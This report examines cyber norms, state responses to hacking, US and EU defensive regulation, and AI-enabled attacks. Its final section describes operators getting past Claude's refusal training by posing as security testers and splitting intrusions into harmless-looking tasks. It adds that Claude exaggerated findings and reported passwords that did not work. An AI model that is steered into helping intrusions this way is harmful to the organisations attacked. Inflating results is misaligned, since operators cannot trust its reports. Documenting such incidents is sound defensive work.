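| July 2015 | Experts from 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms |
| June 2017 | Experts from 25 states | No agreement |
| March 2021 | Working group of all members | Endorsement of the 2015 norms |
| May 2021 | Experts from 25 states | Guidance on applying each norm |
| July 2025 | Second working group of all members | A permanent UN mechanism |

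The 2013 agreement included the United States, Russia and China. *Cyber legalism* (Kello, 2021) explains how such opponents could agree. Western governments supported applying international law because they thought it would restrict hostile hacking. Russia and China could support it because they read the law as restricting very little short of war.

The 2015 norms are more specific. States should not damage critical infrastructure, attack one another's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. They should help a country whose infrastructure is under attack if it asks. Others cover the safety of software supply chains and the reporting of software flaws. NotPetya, which Russian officers hid in a Ukrainian software update, plainly violated the spirit of the supply-chain norm. The NSA's decision to keep the EternalBlue flaw secret from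 Microsoft also fits badly with the norm on reporting.

The norms came five years after Stuxnet became public, but Stuxnet had only a limited role in producing them, because the UN talks had begun long before it.

The 2017 group failed because its members disagreed about how a victim state may respond. According to Ruhl and colleagues, they disputed whether the laws of war apply, whether a state can claim self-defence, and whether it can take countermeasures. Cuba and Russia especially opposed letting states answer a cyberattack by non-cyber means. The talks ended on 23 June 2017, four days before NotPetya. The UN's next agreement came 1,354 days after NotPetya and mostly reaffirmed the 2015 norms.

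Rival resolutions caused part of that delay. After the collapse, Russia sponsored the open working group, the United States sponsored another expert group, and the General Assembly approved both. The open group gave many smaller states their first chance to take part.

### The permanent mechanism

The two tracks have now merged into one body, the UN Global Mechanism. It works in five-year cycles that each end with a review conference (Global Partners Digital, 2026). It takes every decision by consensus (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*), so any member can block a new rule or a penalty for breaking an existing one.

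The Global Mechanism's first year has been mostly procedural. In March 2026 Russia objected to how members had approved the chair's candidacy in advance, though not to the chair herself, Egriselda López of El Salvador (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026)). At the first full session in July, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Delegates also argued over whether states should be able to keep outside organisations from attending. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that several states said AI finds software flaws faster and helps less skilled attackers. Two smaller groups are scheduled to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.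 One will cover emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and the other will cover building countries' ability to protect it.

Most governments have not explained how they think international law applies in cyberspace. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states have published a position. The African Union and the EU have also issued common positions for their members, so more than 37 governments have taken part in the debate.

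Binding treaties exist for cybercrime. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires members to criminalise illegal access to computers, but Russia and China never joined. Russia campaigned for an alternative, and the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024. Both treaties are about prosecuting criminals, and neither sets limits on a government's own hackers.

### Rules from scholars and companies

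Scholars tried to write down the law while diplomats argued about whether and how it applied. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) set out 95 rules. Its experts all agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, the more serious category, which gives the victim a right to defend itself by force. Some thought it was, which means Iran could have had a legal case for striking back, unless the attackers could justify Stuxnet as self-defence against a future Iranian bomb.

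Katagiri (2021), in *Why international law and norms do little in preventing non-state cyber attacks*, found that no state had adopted the experts' classification of Stuxnet as a use of force, and suggests that this was because Stuxnet did not damage physical property. That explanation is hard to accept, since Stuxnet was designed to break centrifuges. Iran's wish to play down the damage and other governments' dislike of its nuclear programme are better explanations.

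The first manual dealt mainly with war, but nearly all known cyber operations happen in peacetime. Cambridge University Press' *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the second edition, therefore added subjects such as sovereignty and human rights in 2017, bringing the total to 154 rules. Neither edition is binding, because the experts wrote in a personal capacity.

Companies also proposed rules. In February 2017 Brad Smith of Microsoft called for a Digital Geneva Convention. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body, modelled on the IAEA, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible. Governments have not turned the proposal into a treaty. In April 2018 Microsoft, Facebook and 32 other companies signed a Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising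 not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses.

The independent investigator was probably the least realistic part. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* points out that the IAEA has a treaty to enforce and can report violators to the Security Council, while a cyber investigator would have no such treaty or power. CSIS also asked organisations that had considered the role what they would do if the evidence led to China or the United States, and they were reluctant to say they would name either country.

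In November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call, nine principles that governments, companies and civil society groups could sign. One was to help prevent foreign interference in elections, a subject missing from the UN's 2015 list. More than 50 states signed at the start, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The United States joined three years later. Signing is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking the principles, so the Paris Call mainly shows who is willing to endorse them.

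### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

The norm against damaging critical infrastructure was first seriously tested within months. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies, the first blackout known to have been caused by a cyberattack. The same day, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on states to be guided by the 2015 norms.

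The hackers had broken in that spring by emailing staff infected documents. They collected passwords, studied the control systems for months, and then remotely opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to close the breakers by hand.

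Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the December 2015 blackout. Almost five years later, in October 2020, the American indictment over NotPetya also covered the blackout. By then the same hackers had attacked Ukraine's grid again.

Russia could have argued that the norm did not cover the attack. The norm applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", which a state can dispute, and the group wrote its norms for peacetime, but Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict. Russia made neither argument. It denied responsibility, as it probably would have done without any norm. The hackers were also inside the companies' networks before the experts finished their report, so the norm would have had to stop an operation already under way, and it evidently did not.

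### What governments did in eleven cases

One blackout can't show whether governments generally follow the rules. Efrony and Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the first Tallinn Manual came out in 2013. For each one, it compared what the states involved said and did with what one would expect under the manual's rules. For example, a government that believed a hack had violated its sovereignty might say so publicly and claim legal remedies.

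Governments rarely agreed on rules or penalties. One study concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that their interest in legal certainty was uneven. Its one reason for optimism was that a growing need to respond to attacks together might make states more open to shared rules. In a reply published in Cambridge University Press' *Bespoke Collection*, another scholar described cyberspace as "underregulated (but not ungoverned)" and thought that unofficial texts like the Tallinn Manual could help the law develop.

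Public statements don't fully show what governments believe, because a government may follow legal advice without mentioning it. After the attack on Sony Pictures, American officials considered striking back at North Korean computers. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later recalled that "the lawyers went nuts", because the strike might have passed through other countries' networks. The government imposed sanctions instead, and to outsiders international law would have seemed to play no part in the response.

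### Light penalties

American penalties came within six weeks of the Sony attack becoming public, but took more than two and a half years after Olympic Destroyer. Such penalties are easy to impose and fairly easy to bear. A government whose diplomat is expelled can send a replacement and expel someone in return. Sanctions on a military intelligence officer freeze assets in a country where the officer probably has none. An indictment is sometimes more of a nuisance, because it makes travel risky. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at a Milan airport at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for Chinese intelligence. But most officers can avoid that risk by staying at home.

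Kello argues that penalties are light largely because Western governments take international law seriously, and it offers them little help in responding to cyber operations. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and almost no cyber operation has come close to that. For lesser wrongs the law allows countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling the attacker's servers. The victim must first show that the other state broke a specific rule, and it is often unclear which rule the theft of an email archive would break. Even then, Kello writes, the victim must give notice, cannot target non-state hackers and cannot have allies join in. It may act only to stop the wrong or obtain reparation, not to deter future ones.

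He uses the term "unpeace" for the acts that fall into this gap, which are more harmful than ordinary rivalry between states but lack the physical violence of war. He infers from the absence of outright cyberwar that deterrence works where the threat of retaliation is clear. Below that level, he thinks, Russia and China have learned that they can do a lot of damage with little risk.

Kello's remedy is "punctuated deterrence", in which a state punishes a whole series of attacks at once, at a time and place that suit it. Suppose a country suffers a leak of stolen emails, a break-in at a ministry and a wave of false news stories over two years. It would add up the harm and impose one large penalty, instead of answering each attack with a few expulsions. The penalty need not involve computers. Kello suggests sanctions on whole industries, tougher terms in arms control talks, or stronger security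 guarantees for Taiwan. He also argues that governments should protect their public debate as seriously as their power stations, and warn openly in advance that they will retaliate.

Kello's description of the gap is convincing, but some governments interpret the limits on countermeasures less strictly than he does. In 2018 Britain said it did not always have to give notice before taking countermeasures, and in 2019 Estonia's president argued that allies could take them together.

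The law also explains light penalties less well than Kello suggests. Governments can already take many unfriendly steps without showing that anyone broke a rule, including imposing most of the sanctions he recommends. In 2016 Obama's advisers held back mainly because they feared an attack on the election and did not want to look partisan, and a new doctrine would not remove either worry. Punctuated deterrence also has a practical problem, because Kello wants the defender both to set the threshold as it likes and to signal clearly. An attacker who can't tell which hack will finally bring a response has less reason to forgo the next one.

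After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries imposed severe economic sanctions similar to his broad ones, and Russian cyber operations continued. This is only a rough test of whether such sanctions deter hacking, because they were a response to the invasion, and Russia could not have expected to escape them by giving up hacking.

### Slow norms and invisible restraint

Defenders of norms reply that Kello wants results too soon. Katagiri summarises a well-known account by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which norms develop in three stages. Advocates first persuade enough states to reach a tipping point, then international organisations and other states spread the norm, and eventually officials follow it out of habit. By that account, the UN norms had reached the second stage by 2021, when all UN members endorsed them. The first treaty limiting nuclear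 tests came in 1963, 18 years after the first nuclear weapons, so a decade without reliable compliance is not unusual.

CSIS takes a position between the two. It agrees with Kello that states will ignore norms that carry no consequences, and calls accusations with no follow-up "useless". But it thinks patient, collective diplomacy can make norms work, and cites the Western campaign in the 1990s to stop China from selling missiles. For several years, Western officials raised the sales with their Chinese counterparts at every meeting and shared evidence as sensitive as satellite images. No group of countries has yet been as persistent in objecting to hacking.

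Restraint is also harder to count than attacks, since cancelled operations usually stay secret, though a few have become public. The United States considered crippling Iraq's financial system before the 2003 invasion and disrupting Libya's air defences in 2011, but decided against both. Kello sees respect for law in decisions like these, but officials reportedly feared that the attack on Iraq would spread to banks elsewhere and that an attack on Libya would set a precedent for Russia and China. Concern about precedent is close to what a norm is supposed to produce, but concern about damage spreading is ordinary caution. CSIS notes that attacks on critical infrastructure are rare, which might reflect the norm, but such attacks are also difficult and risky.

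### Why cyberattacks rarely escalate

Penalties may be weak because states are timid, but people also seem to judge cyberattacks differently from other attacks. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) reviewed war games that the US Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016, in which officials and military officers acted out international crises. Players hesitated to launch cyberattacks because they feared escalation, yet they rarely escalated when the other side launched cyberattacks against them.

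Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested the same idea on the American public in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). Respondents read descriptions of cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks on the United States. They were much less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, even when the effects were the same, so the damage alone did not determine their response.

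*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, reports on simulations in which 259 participants responded to a crisis between two rival states. The researchers varied whether the crisis involved a cyberattack and whether players could use cyber operations in response. Players who had cyber options tended to escalate less, apparently because they could respond without using military force. This complicates Kello's remedy, which would often answer hacking with penalties from outside cyberspace and so give up that advantage.

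None of these participants faced a real crisis, and the finding may not hold for an attack that kills people. In a 2022 study, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed invented television reports of terrorist attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In some of the reports, the attackers used hacking. Viewers strongly supported retaliation for cyberattacks only when the attacks killed people. Governments may therefore have shown restraint so far in large part because the best-known cyberattacks killed few people, if any.

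Cyber weapons can also make a crisis more dangerous without provoking anyone. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a later war game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams could hack the other side's nuclear command systems, and some knew that their own were vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams whose overconfidence in their own hacking tools encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces.

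## Did defences improve?

Penalties rarely stopped attackers, which made better defences important. Defences did improve, but slowly when that required a new law. Engineers usually produced emergency fixes within days. New agencies took anywhere from weeks to years to set up, and binding duties on companies usually took years. The main exception followed the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, when the government imposed binding rules after 20 days.

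| Incident | Response | Kind | Days after the incident became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Patches for both software flaws | Emergency fix | 1 |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Patch for the shortcut flaw | Emergency fix | 21 |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Order to disconnect the software from US government networks | Emergency fix | 0 |
| Morris worm, 1988 | CERT | New body | About 14 |
| Election interference, 2016 | CISA | New body | 885 |
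| SolarWinds, 2020 | Cyber Safety Review Board | New body | 417 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Duty on pipelines to report attacks | Binding duty | 20 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Duty on pipelines to take specific precautions | Binding duty | 73 |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Duty on all critical infrastructure to report attacks | Binding duty | Not in force after 2,158 |

Some of these responses had several causes, so the starting dates for CISA and the general reporting duty are partly a matter of choice.

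### Emergency fixes

The fastest fixes came from people who already controlled the faulty software or the computers running it. On 13 December 2020, the day the SolarWinds operation became public, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the compromised software. It could do this because a 2014 law had given its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, power over other agencies' computer security.

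A fix protects only those who install it, as the unused Microsoft patch of 2017 showed. In December 2021, a serious flaw became widely known in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. Volunteers released a patch within about a day. A government review later predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, partly because many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j.

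Orders do not guarantee compliance either. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors found federal agencies had not taken mandatory steps to protect the computers that run their physical equipment. Hackers had attacked the same kind of equipment in the water sector that summer.

### A new agency without much authority

Congress created CISA in November 2018, but the idea was older than the election interference. In early June 2016, before the DNC intrusion became public, the chairman of a House committee had introduced a bill to turn an existing DHS directorate into a separate cyber agency. The 2018 law did much the same, giving the directorate a clearer mission and a higher rank but little new power over private companies, which own most critical infrastructure. CISA could advise them and share warnings, much as CERT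 had done since 1988.

An agency that depends on voluntary cooperation needs enough staff to be useful to the people it advises. Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that about 1,000 employees left CISA during President Trump's second term. In September 2026 the agency was trying to hire hundreds of people while its latest budget proposal called for further cuts. House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess whether it still had enough staff to do its job.

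### Europe's two directives

The European Union imposed binding duties earlier than the United States, but it also took years to do so. The European Commission proposed the first network security directive in February 2013. The EU adopted it in July 2016, and member states had until May 2018, 11 years after the attacks on Estonia, to write it into national law. The directive required operators of essential services, such as energy, transport and health care, to take precautions and report serious incidents.

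Under the first directive, each country decided which operators were covered. In 2019 the Commission found that the number ranged from 20 to more than 10,000 per country. The second directive, adopted in December 2022, therefore covered most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors automatically. These organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Countries had until October 2024 to put the directive into law, and the next month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not having fully done so.

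The EU adopted the first directive ten months before WannaCry appeared, so the directive was not a response to the worm. Britain, then still in the EU, put it into force on 10 May 2018, 363 days after WannaCry disrupted its hospitals.

### The American reporting law

SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline convinced many in Washington that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major attacks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency, and President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after the invasion began. A commission set up by Congress had recommended a law of this kind in March 2020, nine months before SolarWinds became public.

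Under CIRCIA, organisations must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. But these duties start only once CISA has issued detailed rules. The act gave CISA two years to propose the rules and another 18 months to finish them (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

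CISA published its proposal slightly late, in April 2024, and then missed both the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and a later target of May 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. By then, more than four and a half years after the act became law, its reporting duties had not taken effect.

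The rule's breadth explains much of the delay. The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations across 16 sectors, according to an estimate quoted by Poireault (2026) in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other reporting rules. A lapse in DHS funding then delayed public meetings in spring 2026.

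There is a good argument for a broad reporting rule. Hackers who break into a hospital this week may try a water company next week, and CISA can warn the water company only if the hospital reports the attack. Victims have reasons to stay quiet, so CIRCIA exempts their reports from freedom-of-information requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions. Organisations that fail to report could face subpoenas.

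Nobody can yet measure CIRCIA's effects, but there is some evidence on an older kind of reporting duty. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell customers when hackers stole their data. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 percent. That benefit is modest, and the result may not apply to CIRCIA, which concerns reports to a government agency rather than to customers.

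### Why the pipeline rules came quickly

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide used ransomware to lock business computers at Colonial Pipeline. The group had got in with a leaked password for a remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline supplied roughly 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast, and the six-day shutdown led to petrol shortages and an emergency declaration in Washington, D.C., and 17 states, according to Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023).

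On 27 May the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines. Operators had to report incidents to CISA, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and review their security for gaps within 30 days (TSA, *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators*, 2021). These rules applied only to operators that TSA had notified of their critical status (documents collected by the National Security Archive, 2021). TSA issued a second directive on 19 July, which required specific precautions.

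TSA moved quickly because it already had the legal power. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) explains that TSA may issue emergency directives without notice or public comment. These lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies them. CISA had no such power for CIRCIA, so it had to publish a proposal, read the comments and revise it.

Having one agency, TSA, with clear authority over the industry also helped. Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025) examined SolarWinds, Colonial and a later attack on the health payments company Change Healthcare, and found that the US government as a whole had no lead agency and coordinated poorly. But TSA could issue a directive without first solving that problem.

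The power alone was not enough, however. TSA had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines, and in 2014 its pipeline security branch had one employee. The fuel shortages changed its approach. A TSA official quoted in E&E News' *How the Colonial pipeline hack galvanized a nation at risk* called the attack "a galvanizing and catalytic event". Cybersecurity Dive attributed Congress's interest that year to the attack's direct effects on lawmakers' constituents.

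In the Salt Typhoon hacks, Chinese government hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, but customers' phones kept working. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law required phone companies to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling in November under new leadership. Nearly two years after the hacks became public, two senators introduced a bill for voluntary standards (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The change of administration explains some of the difference from the response to Colonial, but Salt Typhoon also caused no queues at petrol stations, which would have made inaction embarrassing.

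Acting quickly had drawbacks. TSA later replaced many of its detailed instructions with security goals that operators could meet in their own way. It also had to keep renewing the directives because they were temporary, and it did not propose a permanent regulation until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

### How disasters change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of such timing in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that policy changes when officials are paying attention to a problem, specialists have already worked out a proposal, and the politics are favourable, for example because there is a new government. He called the short period when all three conditions hold a policy window. A disaster can open a window by drawing attention to a problem, but if nobody has a workable proposal, the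 window may close before anyone can write one.

Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that affects a particular place or group and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year after a long deadlock. The encyclopaedia entry *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

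Kingdon's account fits CISA and CIRCIA well, since proposals for both existed before the incidents that people credit with creating them. It also fits the failure of a 2012 bill to set security standards for critical infrastructure, which the Senate blocked when no attack had yet caused visible, large-scale harm to Americans. It fits the response to the Colonial Pipeline attack less well, because TSA had the legal power to act but no well-designed rules ready. The account is also hard to prove wrong, since someone has usually proposed a reform before it happens.

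Birkland's definition helps explain why Colonial had more immediate effects than SolarWinds. Drivers and officials learned of the fuel shortage at the same time, whereas the SolarWinds hackers had been copying data for months and most citizens never noticed harm. Many cyber incidents lack a clear beginning. In *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) compared them with natural disasters and noted that the early stages of a major cyber incident can be hard to tell from an everyday one. But SolarWinds helped produce CIRCIA, so an incident can change policy without meeting all of Birkland's conditions.

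### Evidence from Congress, Lithuania and an experiment

The number of new laws is a rough test of whether cyber incidents act as focusing events. The Congressional Research Service searched for bills matching the word "cyber" in each two-year Congress from 2013 to 2024. Thirteen became law in 2017–18, after the election interference and in the same period as WannaCry and NotPetya. Fourteen became law in 2021–22, after SolarWinds and in the same period as the Colonial Pipeline attack. Between three and eight became law in each of the other four Congresses.

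Party control explains this pattern as well as the theory does. One party held the presidency and both houses of Congress in both peak periods, but in none of the other four. The count also depends on what qualifies as a cyber law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists only five laws for 2017–18, along with 94 hearings. The hearings show that Congress was paying attention, but six periods are too few to separate the effects of incidents from those of party control.

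In a case study drawing on interviews, Vilpišauskas, a political scientist at Vilnius University, traced how Lithuania responded to cyberattacks attributed to Russia. The attacks drew politicians' attention, but Lithuania took a decade to build an adequate system. Policymakers understood little about cybersecurity, gave it few resources and divided responsibility among several institutions. The main reform came in 2017–18, after Russia's 2014 aggression against Ukraine had made cybersecurity a matter of national security and an election had created an opportunity for change. Russia's much larger invasion in 2022 led only to operational changes, perhaps because Lithuania had already carried out the main reform.

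Lewallen (2021), in *Emerging technologies and problem definition uncertainty*, found a similar problem with divided responsibility in the United States. As more kinds of equipment became vulnerable, more bodies could claim authority over cybersecurity. Congress relied heavily on agency officials as witnesses and focused on how existing regulations might apply. Lewallen argues that this can produce piecemeal rules that benefit the regulated industries. The pipeline directives were piecemeal, since they did nothing to protect hospitals or water companies.

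Public opinion does not seem to be the main obstacle. In a 2021 experiment, Keren Snider and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis invented television reports about cyberattacks on infrastructure. Watching the reports made people feel more threatened, which increased their support for strict cybersecurity regulation. But the study measured opinions soon after a vivid report, and a law may need public support for years.

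### The Cyber Safety Review Board

American air safety improved partly because independent investigators examine crashes and publish the causes. In May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds hack became public, President Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It started work in February 2022, with members from federal agencies and private companies. Biden had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, but it reviewed the Log4j flaw first and never published an investigation of the hack.

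Its best-known investigation concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that let people into their email accounts. They read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft should have retired the key, which dated from 2016, and could not establish how the hackers had obtained it.

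In April 2024 the board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) reports that Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was adopting the 16 recommendations that applied to it. The paper also credits the board with strengthening security across the industry. The public criticism put pressure on Microsoft, but the company's promises are weaker evidence of better defences than a measured fall in successful attacks would be.

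The board also had serious weaknesses. Egan and Nie point out that its members worked part-time, it had few resources, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. A less cooperative company than Microsoft could have refused to answer the board's questions.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. The memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. It did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the board lost all its members in the middle of investigating Salt Typhoon (TechTarget, *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*). SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* described the board as one of the few bright spots at CISA. Australia has since created its own review board, partly on the American model.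 A bill introduced in Congress in November 2026 would create a new US board covering both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Better investigations and faster reports help only if someone repairs the software, and the number of known flaws is growing faster. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

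Repairs have not kept up. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI models had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 4 percent fixed. The figure may be too low, since some reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the list showing it. But maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to confirm each flaw, write a repair that does not break anything else and release it. Users then have to install it. FBI officials urged organisations to patch continuously instead of every three months, according to Starks's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (2026), but that does not help with flaws that have no patch.

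Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed steady. The number of recorded flaws has doubled, so attackers are exploiting roughly twice as many. Defenders could ignore most of the backlog if they knew which flaws attackers would choose. CISA publishes a list of exploited flaws that federal agencies must fix by set deadlines, but it adds a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack.

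## How have states responded when people attacked with AI?

AI helps attackers as well as the researchers who look for flaws to fix them. Between January 2024 and October 2026, AI played a part in a phone message that faked a president's voice, a spying campaign, a hack of a government and the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. All four count as AI-enabled incidents because people planned them. Governments responded mostly with existing laws and methods.

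### A fake Biden in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged Democrats to "save" their votes for the November election. The people behind the call used AI to clone the voice but did everything else themselves, from writing the message to paying for the calls.

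On 6 February, New Hampshire's attorney general named a Texas company as the source of the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also told a company that had originated the calls to stop, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *FCC* (2024). On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. State authorities were still investigating at the time, according to Route Fifty's *FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal* (2024).

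Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the FCC's commissioners voted unanimously to apply an existing law, a 1991 act restricting junk calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices. They ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial", so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. The FCC (2024) announced that the ruling took effect immediately and gave state attorneys general a new tool against voice-cloning scams.

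The FCC could act quickly because, like the TSA after the Colonial Pipeline attack, it already had the authority. It had also begun an inquiry into AI and illegal robocalls in November 2023, two months before the fake Biden call, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The ruling probably changed less than its speed suggests, because the Biden message was a recording and the 1991 act arguably covered it already. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, soon admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to warn people about AI. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 for disguising the number the calls came from, a practice much older than AI voice cloning. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

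### Spies who used Claude

The next case involved far more AI. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Over the next ten days it closed the group's accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It told the public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

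A human operator began each attack by entering a target into a program the group had built. The program split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which mostly used ordinary open-source security-testing tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with hacking, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Each task also looked harmless by itself.

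Claude mapped the target's network, looked for a flaw and wrote code to exploit it. A human then decided whether to go ahead. In one example from the report, Claude's part took one to four hours and the human's part took two to ten minutes. Humans also approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to take.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which covers running the attacks but apparently not preparing for them. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the program and that this was the hardest part. He thought that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the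 operators had to check its results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* called the campaign the dawn of a new era, but acknowledged that it was not entirely autonomous.

### An accusation from a company

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company's report did not explain how it reached that conclusion. On 14 November, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

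Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could keep the same hours. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them.

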